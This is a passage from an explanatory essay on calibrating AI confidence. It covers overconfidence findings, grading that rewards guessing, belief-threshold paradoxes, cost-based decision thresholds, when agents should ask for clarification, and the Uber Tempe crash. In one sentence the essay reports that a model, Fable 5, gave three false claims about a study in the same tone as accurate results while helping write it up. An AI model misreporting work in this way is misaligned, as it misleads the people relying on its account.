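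Good overall calibration can also hide miscalibration on one kind of input. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence for every page it reads, and is right on 98% of typed pages and 82% of handwritten ones. If a test contains equal numbers of each, the ECE is zero. For someone who uses the agent only on handwritten pages, it is still overconfident by 8 percentage points.

Testing each context separately helps, but every answer belongs to many contexts at once. A page can be handwritten, in French and about medicine, and there may be too few such pages to measure how often the system is right about them. The robot had the same difficulty with the fire door, which belonged to two groups with different shares of open doors.

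### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

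The researchers also designed a task whose difficulty they could vary while keeping everything else the same. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the person's age at death. The model also had to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the correct probability from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the correct figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, when the correct figure was 92.0%.

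Psychologists have known about this hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that gave 60% confidence for every answer would show the effect in its most extreme form. The overall gap of 9 points therefore depends partly on how hard the questions were, and the same models might have looked underconfident on an easier test.

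Some models responded to difficulty much better than others. The correlation between stated and correct probabilities averaged 0.94 for the five models that their developers marketed as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

*Confidence Bench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four categories. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four. One category contained questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best models tended to state 25% confidence on these, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right more often than that, perhaps because some of the wrong options were less plausible.

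Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected result of guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The researchers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so the random guesser scores worse than ten of the models despite being perfectly calibrated. Still, a model that scores worse than the random guesser is stating very misleading confidence levels.

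Opus 4.6 also made some forecasts that were more cautious than its own analysis. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a question about whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The model multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by a historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million, but then put the probability at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. An estimate just above the threshold supports a probability only a little above 50%, but 25% is still hard to reconcile with it. The example comes from an audit of 130 of the model's worst forecasts, so it can't show how common the problem is.

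Overconfidence remains common on less familiar tasks. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to fill gaps in proofs and found that many were badly calibrated, mostly because they were too confident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging a writer's age and reports that in five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so stated confidence was better for identifying which model had answered than for judging whether the answer was right. The study covers only this one unusual task, and the result may not apply to ordinary questions.

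### Agents that have to find the evidence

An agent often has to search for evidence before it can answer, and its confidence should reflect the chance that it missed something. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested whether it does, using agents based on models from six companies. The agents answered 41 questions about invented financial records, three times each. In one condition, the agent's folder contained only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also contained many irrelevant ones.

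All six agents were less accurate with the cluttered folder. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, for the model that put the most answers in that range and the one whose confidence varied most usefully:

| | Folder | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Clean | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Cluttered | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
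| Claude Fable 5 | Clean | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cluttered | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol behaved much like the system that always states 98%. It stated at least 90% confidence in every answer from the clean folder, so a threshold of 90% wouldn't have caught any of its mistakes. In this range, Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated with the clean folder and about 5 points overconfident with the cluttered one. But when it stated between 80% and 89%, it was right only about 65% of the time with either folder, though that figure is rough because there were only 46 such answers.

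Sánchez works for a company, Toryx, and the study is small. Each question appears three times, so the 123 answers provide much less information than answers to 123 different questions would. If they provide only as much as answers to 41 different questions, GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy could be off by about 11 points by chance, which is still less than the gap of nearly 16 points.

A more serious problem is that the grading program rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". With the original marks, 72% of the six agents' wrong answers from cluttered folders had a stated confidence of 80% or more. Provisional corrections lowered this to about 50%. Confident mistakes are still common, but the agents were probably less overconfident than they appear in the table.

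A single confidence score for a whole answer also can't distinguish its true parts from its false ones. While helping Sánchez with the paper, Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results and three false claims about the study in the same tone.

### How training changes calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and developers score these predictions with the logarithmic rule. Because the rule is proper, this stage rewards calibrated probabilities. Later training, which turns this base model into an assistant that follows instructions, often makes calibration worse.

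Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and assistant versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. Measured by token probabilities, the assistants in their usual chat format were about 5 points more accurate than the base versions, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was about 16 points higher. For Qwen3 30B, ECE was 0.04 in the base version and 0.14 in the assistant.

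Some of this damage is easy to repair. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined four families of small open models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that raters prefer. Overconfidence rose by 9 points, while accuracy hardly changed. A temperature adjustment, which makes extreme token probabilities more moderate, removed nearly all of the increase in calibration error. The training had exaggerated the probabilities but barely changed how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

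Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer that appeared to be their own. They showed a model a question with a possible answer, presented either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. When the answer appeared as its own, the model's stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average. When models answered in words ranging from "very low" to "very high" instead, the difference was equivalent to 27 points.

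This suggests an easy remedy, which is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence number. In the experiment, this usually improved calibration. But each model rated all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The remedy might help less, or even do harm, with a model such as Opus 4.6 that is already underconfident in its chosen answers.

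### Grading that rewards guessing

Models also state falsehoods without any sign of doubt. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that such errors begin in the first stage of training and persist because of how developers test models.

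Suppose a base model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but any date the model writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. It could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", but then it would be bad at predicting text, which often does contain dates. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate must be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

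Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours guessing.

The later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. The researchers propose that each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess is worth

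p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

One experiment tested four leading models with a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and declines to answer if the two replies disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

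A similar trade-off appears in Claude Mythos 5.1, released in 2026. Anthropic's system card, a document describing the model's tests, reports that the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. It would have scored higher than Mythos 5 on a test that counts only right answers, but its net score, which also accounts for wrong answers, was slightly lower.

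The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful method, but not how much of the problem they have caused. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to guess, but do not separate them experimentally. The argument also doesn't explain why stated confidence is too high. A test that counts right answers ignores confidence, so a model could guess and state 20% confidence without losing points. Preference training is a more likely cause of this overconfidence, since raters may prefer answers that sound sure.

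Stating the penalty also helps only if models respond to it. Moon told small open models to answer only if their probability of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. The four larger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did decline more questions as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

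Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Their three categories of right, wrong and declined also exclude hedged replies such as "I would guess March, but I'm not sure", which are often the most useful.

### Training with a scoring rule

Another approach is to reward the confidence number itself. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that trains a model to give a calibrated confidence number with each answer. Prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence, and its results depend on the wording, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

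The Brier score alone would be a poor reward for this purpose. A model could give a deliberately absurd answer, state 0% and receive a perfect score. A simple solution is to award one point for a right answer and then subtract the Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model earns the most on average when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. Its average reward is then p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honestly stated confidence, an answer with a 0.6 probability of being right earns 0.36 on average, and an absurd answer with no chance of being right earns nothing. Unlike ordinary grading, this reward penalizes false claims of certainty.

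A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its honest confidence, but the model still has to learn which answers deserve higher confidence. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to state confidence close to an estimate based on its own token probabilities. In two of three runs, it learned to state 29% for about 99% of its answers. This greatly improved its Brier score, because it had previously stated nearly 100% for almost everything, but it made the stated confidence useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better in a single run. It used 14 different confidence values, and answering only when its stated confidence was above 75% scored better than never answering.

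Developers can also correct a system's stated confidence after training, without changing the model. If a system is right 82% of the time when it states 98%, they can replace 98% with 82%. The correction can't distinguish between answers that had the same stated confidence, and it may fail on different questions. When Moon fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, answering only when the corrected confidence was above 75% scored worse than never answering.

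## Deciding what to do with an uncertain conclusion

A system with accurate confidence numbers still has to decide when to act on them. One simple policy is to pick a threshold, such as 0.99, and treat every conclusion above it as settled. The system can then store the conclusion as a plain fact and reason from it later without going back to the evidence. This policy corresponds to what philosophers call the Lockean thesis, the view that an agent should believe a claim if and only if its degree of belief in it is above a certain threshold (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Formal Representations of Belief*). Two puzzles from the 1960s show how this policy can lead a system to store conclusions that contradict each other.

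### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg imagined a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The paradox comes from three premises that each look reasonable:

- A claim is acceptable if its probability is above 0.99.
- If two claims are acceptable, so is the claim that both are true.
- A contradiction is never acceptable.

In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, which is high enough for the system to accept that it will lose. Together, these 1,000 conclusions imply that every ticket will lose. But one ticket is certain to win, so the system has accepted a contradiction. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction. At a threshold of 0.9999, any lottery with more than 10,000 tickets does.

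David Makinson's preface paradox leads to the same kind of contradiction as the lottery paradox. An author has checked every statement in a book and has good reason to accept each one. But even carefully checked books usually contain mistakes, so the author admits in the preface that this one probably does too. Suppose the book has 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.995. The probability that they are all true is 0.995^1000, or about 0.007, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.993. That makes "at least one statement is false" acceptable too, even though it contradicts the 1,000 statements taken together.

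Refusing to accept any claim that rests only on known odds might avoid the lottery paradox, but not the preface paradox, where the author has specific evidence for each statement. An agent that fills its notes with things it has checked also has specific evidence for each one. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* treats merely statistical evidence as a separate difficulty for the thesis. Kyburg's draft *Giving up Certainties* gives the example of an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. If someone reports each length as the reading plus or minus 0.8, only about one report in 16,000 is wrong, and any engineer would accept each report, but after 100,000 reports at least one is almost certainly wrong.

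### Three replies and their costs

Kyburg gives up the premise about combining claims. His *Evidential and Practical Certainty* describes a system with two bodies of knowledge. The evidential one contains what no further observation will call into question in the current context, such as instrument readings and the instrument's usual errors. The practical one contains every claim that is probable enough given the evidential one. Anything that follows from a single accepted claim is also acceptable, but a conclusion that needs several premises is acceptable only if those premises are probable enough together. An engineer planning a bridge can take the accepted distance as given. An insurer can take an accepted survival rate as given and use it to calculate the probability that a particular patient will survive.

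This makes stored conclusions harder to reuse. Ordinary databases and theorem provers combine their facts freely, which Kyburg's system can't do. If a plan depends on 20 independent facts with a probability of 0.995 each, the probability that they are all true is only 0.90. The system has to go back to the evidence to find this out, which storing conclusions was supposed to avoid. *Giving up Certainties* adds that the right threshold depends on how much is at stake, so a fact that is probable enough for one task may not be for the next.

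Hannes Leitgeb (2014), in *Lecture 3*, changes the premise about thresholds by proposing that belief corresponds to a "stably high" degree of belief, one that stays high when the agent learns certain other things. In one version, a claim's probability must stay above one half when the agent learns anything compatible with the claim. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test because its probability would drop to exactly one half if the agent learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2. Claims that pass the test never contradict each other, and a system can combine them freely.

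The result of Leitgeb's test, however, depends on how finely the system divides the possibilities. Suppose a coding agent is 0.9 confident that a fault is in file A. If it distinguishes only "file A" from "somewhere else", the claim is stable. But if it distinguishes between ten functions in the file, each with a probability of 0.09, the claim is no longer stable. If software tests cleared nine of the functions, the fault could still be in the tenth, but the probability of file A would fall to 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. So the agent may have to give up a stored conclusion because it started to distinguish between functions, even without new evidence. Leitgeb's test also prevents the author in the preface paradox from accepting all 1,000 statements, because they are so unlikely to all be true. A system with a large memory would have the same problem.

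Richard Jeffrey, who devised the rule for uncertain evidence, proposes that a system keep only probabilities and never accept a conclusion as true. It can then give 0.999 to each lottery ticket losing and 0 to all of them losing without contradiction. But it can never store a conclusion as a plain fact, so each time it reuses one, it needs the probability and some record of what the conclusion depends on. *Giving up Certainties* points out other problems. Probabilities from several experts are rarely consistent, and the easiest ones to adjust are conditional probabilities, which determine how the system learns. Agents that share their knowledge also have to resolve disagreements about every number.

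Jeffrey's reply is the most accurate of the three, but it requires more memory than most designers can provide. Kyburg's seems the most practical for an agent. The agent can treat a conclusion as settled for one task, keep a link to the evidence, and check again before combining many conclusions or using one where a mistake would do more harm.

### A threshold from the costs of error

If the threshold depends on what is at stake, it should be possible to calculate it. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that nobody uses a certain file. Deleting it gains 1 unit of value if the agent is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, while leaving the file alone gains and loses nothing. With a probability p of being right, a gain G and a loss L, the expected gain from deleting is

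p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when

p > L / (L + G)

For this file the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%, so the agent should leave it alone. Deleting it would lose 4.05 on average.

If there is a backup, a mistake loses only the time needed to restore the file, say 5 units. The threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83%, and the agent should delete the file, for an expected gain of 0.70, even though it has learned nothing new about whether anyone uses the file. A rule that treats everything above 90% as true would delete the file even without a backup, which would be a mistake. The 75% threshold in Kalai and colleagues' proposal for grading tests comes from the same formula.

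The calculation has to include the loss from doing nothing. Suppose the disk is nearly full, and leaving the file in place will mean a loss of 10 units whether or not anyone uses it. Deleting without a backup still loses 4.05 on average, but that is now better than losing 10. The threshold for deleting drops to 90/101, or about 89%. Waymo's cars faced a similar trade-off during the power failure in San Francisco, when they blocked the road while waiting for confirmation.

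The formula also depends on the 95% being calibrated. If the agent is right only 80% of the time when it states 95%, deleting files that have backups loses 0.2 units per file on average. Very high thresholds are the hardest to apply, because it takes hundreds of past cases to tell whether the agent is right 99% of the time when it states 99%.

### When a check is worth its cost

The agent can also find out more before it decides. Suppose a perfect check reduces the agent's gain by 0.2 units, whatever the result. There is a 95% chance that the check will show the file is unused, in which case the agent deletes it and gains 1 unit from the deletion. Otherwise the agent leaves the file alone. The expected gain is 0.95 − 0.2, or 0.75 units.

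| Expected gain | No backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | −4.05 | 0.70 |
| Leave the file | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then decide | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected gain from deciding with it minus the expected gain from the best decision without it. An agent should skip a check if its drawbacks outweigh that value. Without a backup, the perfect check is worth 0.95, because the agent's best choice without it is to leave the file and gain nothing. With a backup, the check is worth only 0.25. A check that couldn't change what the agent does is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is.

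Real checks miss things. Suppose the agent searches the code for mentions of the file, and this search detects 90% of the files that are in use and never flags an unused one. Among 1,000 such files, 950 are unused and 50 are in use. The search clears all 950 unused files and misses 5 of the 50 in use. Deleting all 955 gains 950 units and loses 500. Subtracting 200 for the searches leaves a net gain of 250, or 0.25 per file. But if the search detects only 80% of the files in use, it misses 10, and deleting the cleared files would lose 1,000 units to gain 950. The agent should then leave every file alone, even when the search finds no mention of it, so searching would only lose 0.2 units per file.

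Two of these weaker searches can be worth running together, even though an agent that evaluated each one separately would run neither. If their misses are independent, only 2 of the 50 files in use pass both, and the expected gain, net of the searches, is about 0.36 per file.

### Asking a person or looking for a fact

Which check to use depends on where the missing information is. Suppose a user tells the agent to delete "the old report", and the folder contains two reports. If the agent can't tell whether "old" means last year's report or a draft that someone has since replaced, it might give each file a probability of 0.5. It has to ask the user, because nothing in the folder shows which one they meant. Suppose instead that the user said "the report nobody has opened this year". The agent might again give each file 0.5, but it should check the access log rather than ask, because the user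 may not know the answer and could reasonably be annoyed by the question.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, describe a method called PROUR that separates these cases. At each step, a language model makes five separate guesses at what the user wants. For each guess, it gives probabilities for the agent's next action. PROUR then calculates entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is 0 if one action is certain and 1 bit if two actions are equally likely. The total splits into two parts:

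entropy of the averaged probabilities = disagreement between guesses + average entropy within a guess

With the ambiguous request, some guesses about the user's goal clearly imply one report and some the other. If they divide evenly, the disagreement is 1 bit and the entropy within each guess is 0. With the missing fact, every guess is the same and leaves the two files equally likely, so the disagreement is 0 and the entropy within each guess is 1 bit. If the disagreement is high, PROUR asks the user. If only the entropy within guesses is high, it looks for facts. Otherwise, it acts. It asks before looking for facts because what to look up may depend on what the user meant.

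The researchers tested PROUR on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They classified 19,022 steps at which information was missing and found that 89.1% lacked information about the world rather than the user's wishes, so an agent that could only ask the user questions would usually be asking the wrong source. With a small model as the agent, PROUR raised the average success rate from 17.4% to 28.2% and reduced the average number of steps from 28.9 to 21.3. A version that only asked users had a success rate of 25.2%, and one that only looked for facts had a success rate of 22.9%.

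Much of the gain came from better questions. Replacing PROUR's trained question-writer with the same small model before that training reduced success to 22.5%. The entropy calculation added less. Prompting a model to choose between acting, asking and searching gave 25.8%, and the difference of 2.4 points is only about four of the 165 test tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler method that keeps the same distinction. The agent writes one number for how unclear the request is and another for its confidence in the action, and it must ask if the first number reaches a threshold.

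Language models don't reliably ask for clarification when they should. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when told to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous, although such documents can't show which meaning the user had in mind.

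*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether models ask for clarification at the right moments, using recordings in which a helper tells a worker which piece to place. When GPT-5 was given pictures of the pieces, it asked on 22.3% of the turns where the recorded worker had chosen the wrong piece and on 11.1% of the others. With text descriptions, the two rates did not differ significantly. GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the researchers to tell whether it asked at the right moments.

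A model may also fail to ask for clarification because it has learned only one meaning of the question. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) estimates how many interpretations of a question a particular model has learned and can answer, and uses that number to decide whether the model should answer, ask or abstain. This helps the model make better use of the interpretations it has, but if the user meant one it has never encountered, it will still answer the wrong question.

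An agent should abstain when acting has a negative expected value and no available question or search is worth the effort, as in the example of leaving the file alone. It should normally report what it couldn't settle, because the user may have an easier way to find out.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced an influential method for deciding when to ask, called KnowNo. Their example is a robot that someone tells to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

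1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses between the five as in a multiple-choice test, and the program reads off the probability it gives to each.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

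The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Ren and colleagues collect 400 practice scenarios with known answers and give each a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. For a target of 85%, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 341st as the threshold. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. A new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places in the ranking that now includes it. The right option is in the set if the new scenario's score is no higher than the 341st, and the chance of that is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. The researchers actually use a slightly stricter threshold, to allow for an unlucky choice of practice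 scenarios.

This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time with both Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 had an unexplained preference for options D and E. With GPT-3.5, the weaker model, the robot asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% with PaLM 2. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes that the method limits the risk of failure without verifying any individual action, which is useful because a robot cannot verify what a user meant.

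The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same source as the practice ones, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, and the robot can do what it plans. The last condition failed in the kitchen, where the plans were right 87% of the time but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The 85% is also an average over all scenarios, so the robot could do much worse on one kind of request.

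It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave can start a fire, while bringing someone the wrong soft drink hardly matters. As the file example showed, such different risks should have very different thresholds. A single target of 85% is too low for the microwave and probably too high for the drink. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) report in *AmbiK* that later work has begun to take the risk of each action into account.

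### Successors to KnowNo

AmbiK is a harder test, made up of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. One task in each pair is clear, such as pouring coffee into a ceramic mug, and the other is ambiguous, such as pouring it into "a mug" when there are several. The robot should ask about preferences but not about common sense, such as whether to toast bread in the toaster. Ivanova and colleagues tried KnowNo and two related methods with four language models, and the robot typically either always asked or never did. Telling the model to label its choice "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better. The GPT models tended to put nearly all their probability on one option, which gave the methods little information for deciding when to ask. The newest model in the test was from 2024, so current ones may do better.

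To reduce the number of questions, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small model with a penalty for any wrong option left in the set alongside the right one. On simulated missions with a target of 95%, the robot asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. Before any training it had asked at every step, so most of the improvement came from teaching the model the task. The missions were clear instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", so the person was making up for the model's lack of skill rather than clarifying what they wanted.

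Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out every plan. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A model then compares the instruction with these options, which always include "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over the controls and the robot learns from the correction.

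Before scoring the options, the method also has the model list what the user might have meant and give each possibility a probability. If the instruction is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the possibilities are that the user is left-handed or right-handed. This step matters most if all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, because a choice based only on those results would favor that hole with high confidence and ignore the possibility that the user is left-handed. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene for about 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit. The difference was very small for inserting the block, at 5% compared with 6%.

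KnowNo's assumption that people always answer correctly is also doubtful. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) addresses this by generating questions that are easier to answer, since a question that would in theory remove the most uncertainty is of little use if the user misunderstands it.

The condition that new scenarios resemble the practice ones is probably the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. Wang and colleagues' robot completed 98% of missions in a new environment with unfamiliar objects, against a target of 95%, but the mathematics didn't guarantee that result. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies a related method to robots moving among other agents and acknowledges that the method will perform worse if conditions change after deployment. Even in the experiments,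 its robot didn't exactly meet its 99% safety target, because the program had to estimate the safety margin and the estimates were imperfect.

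## Confidence over a long sequence of actions

An action can change the facts that an agent has just estimated. A robot that pushes a door may open it, so its earlier confidence that the door was closed no longer applies, even though its sensors have returned nothing new. Over a long task, an agent has to update its estimates after every action it takes.

### Predicting, then correcting

After its two sensor readings, the robot at the door was 0.625 confident that the door was open. Suppose it now pushes the door. A push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open door open. The robot can revise its confidence before it looks again:

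P(open after push) = 1 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.925

Engineers call this step prediction. With more than two possibilities, the robot does the same sum for each new state, adding up the chance of reaching it from every old state:

P(new state) = sum over old states of P(new state | old state, action) × P(old state)

The next step, correction, applies Bayes' rule to a new sensor reading, with 0.925 as the prior. If that reading occurs with probability 0.5 at an open door and 0.6 at a closed one, the robot's confidence that the door is open falls to 0.911. The robot then predicts the effect of its next action, and the two steps repeat.

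The robot doesn't need to store its old readings, because the current number summarises them. This works only if the robot keeps track of everything in the past that affects the future. Suppose a push fails at one closed door in five because that door is locked. A second push will fail there too, so the confidence that the door is open should stay at 0.925. A robot that gave every push a fresh 0.8 chance of opening a closed door would reach 0.985 after two pushes and 0.997 after three, even if the door was locked. To avoid this error, it should treat "closed" and "locked" as separate states.

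When an object is moving, the robot also has to estimate the object's speed and direction. It cannot work these out from a single location, so it compares several locations over time. If it discards the earlier ones, it has to start again.

### The test car in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documented a fatal case of this. On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

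Uber's software assigned each object a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier locations and the usual goal of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. But according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using an object's earlier locations whenever its class changed. Objects classed as "other" also had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

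| Seconds before impact | Class | Earlier locations | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Unavailable | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Unavailable | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Used | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Lost at each switch | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Unavailable | Stationary |
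| 2.5 | Bicycle | Used | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Unavailable | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Unavailable | Along the car's own lane |

Nearly every time the software reclassified the woman, it predicted that she would stay where she was. The exception came 1.2 seconds before impact, when it reclassified her as a bicycle. It again had no earlier locations to use, but it assigned the bicycle the goal of travelling along the car's lane, which put her in the car's path. Until then, the software had planned to steer around her.

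The earlier locations were still good evidence, because where the object had been didn't depend on what it was. In a reason maintenance system like Doyle's, withdrawing "this is a vehicle" would also withdraw "it will continue along its lane", but the recorded locations would stay. Those locations led across the road, while the software only ever predicted that the object would move along a lane or stay still.

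Keeping the history might not have been enough. Even when the software kept the same classification long enough to use earlier locations, it predicted movement along the left lane. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

Other safeguards failed too. When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The system relied on the human operator to take over, but she had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show. Uber's system had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

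Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier locations when it reclassifies the object. In Uber's simulation with its September 2018 software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. That version included many other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier locations helped.

### Why step confidences do not multiply

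A language-model agent usually works from its trajectory, the text of everything it has done and observed so far, rather than from an explicit table of how its actions change the world. Researchers can prompt it for a confidence estimate at each step, but multiplying these estimates may not give the chance that the whole task will succeed.

Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. A task has two steps, and both depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product of the two confidences is 1/4. But if both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds.

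The same thing can happen when a coding agent guesses which of two versions of a library a program uses. If two edits rely on that guess, they work or fail together. If one edit needs the old version and the other needs the new one, they can't both work.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, from −1 to 1. When both rates are 1/2, this is 1/4 + ρ/4, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

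An agent can safely multiply a different set of numbers, the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones succeeded:

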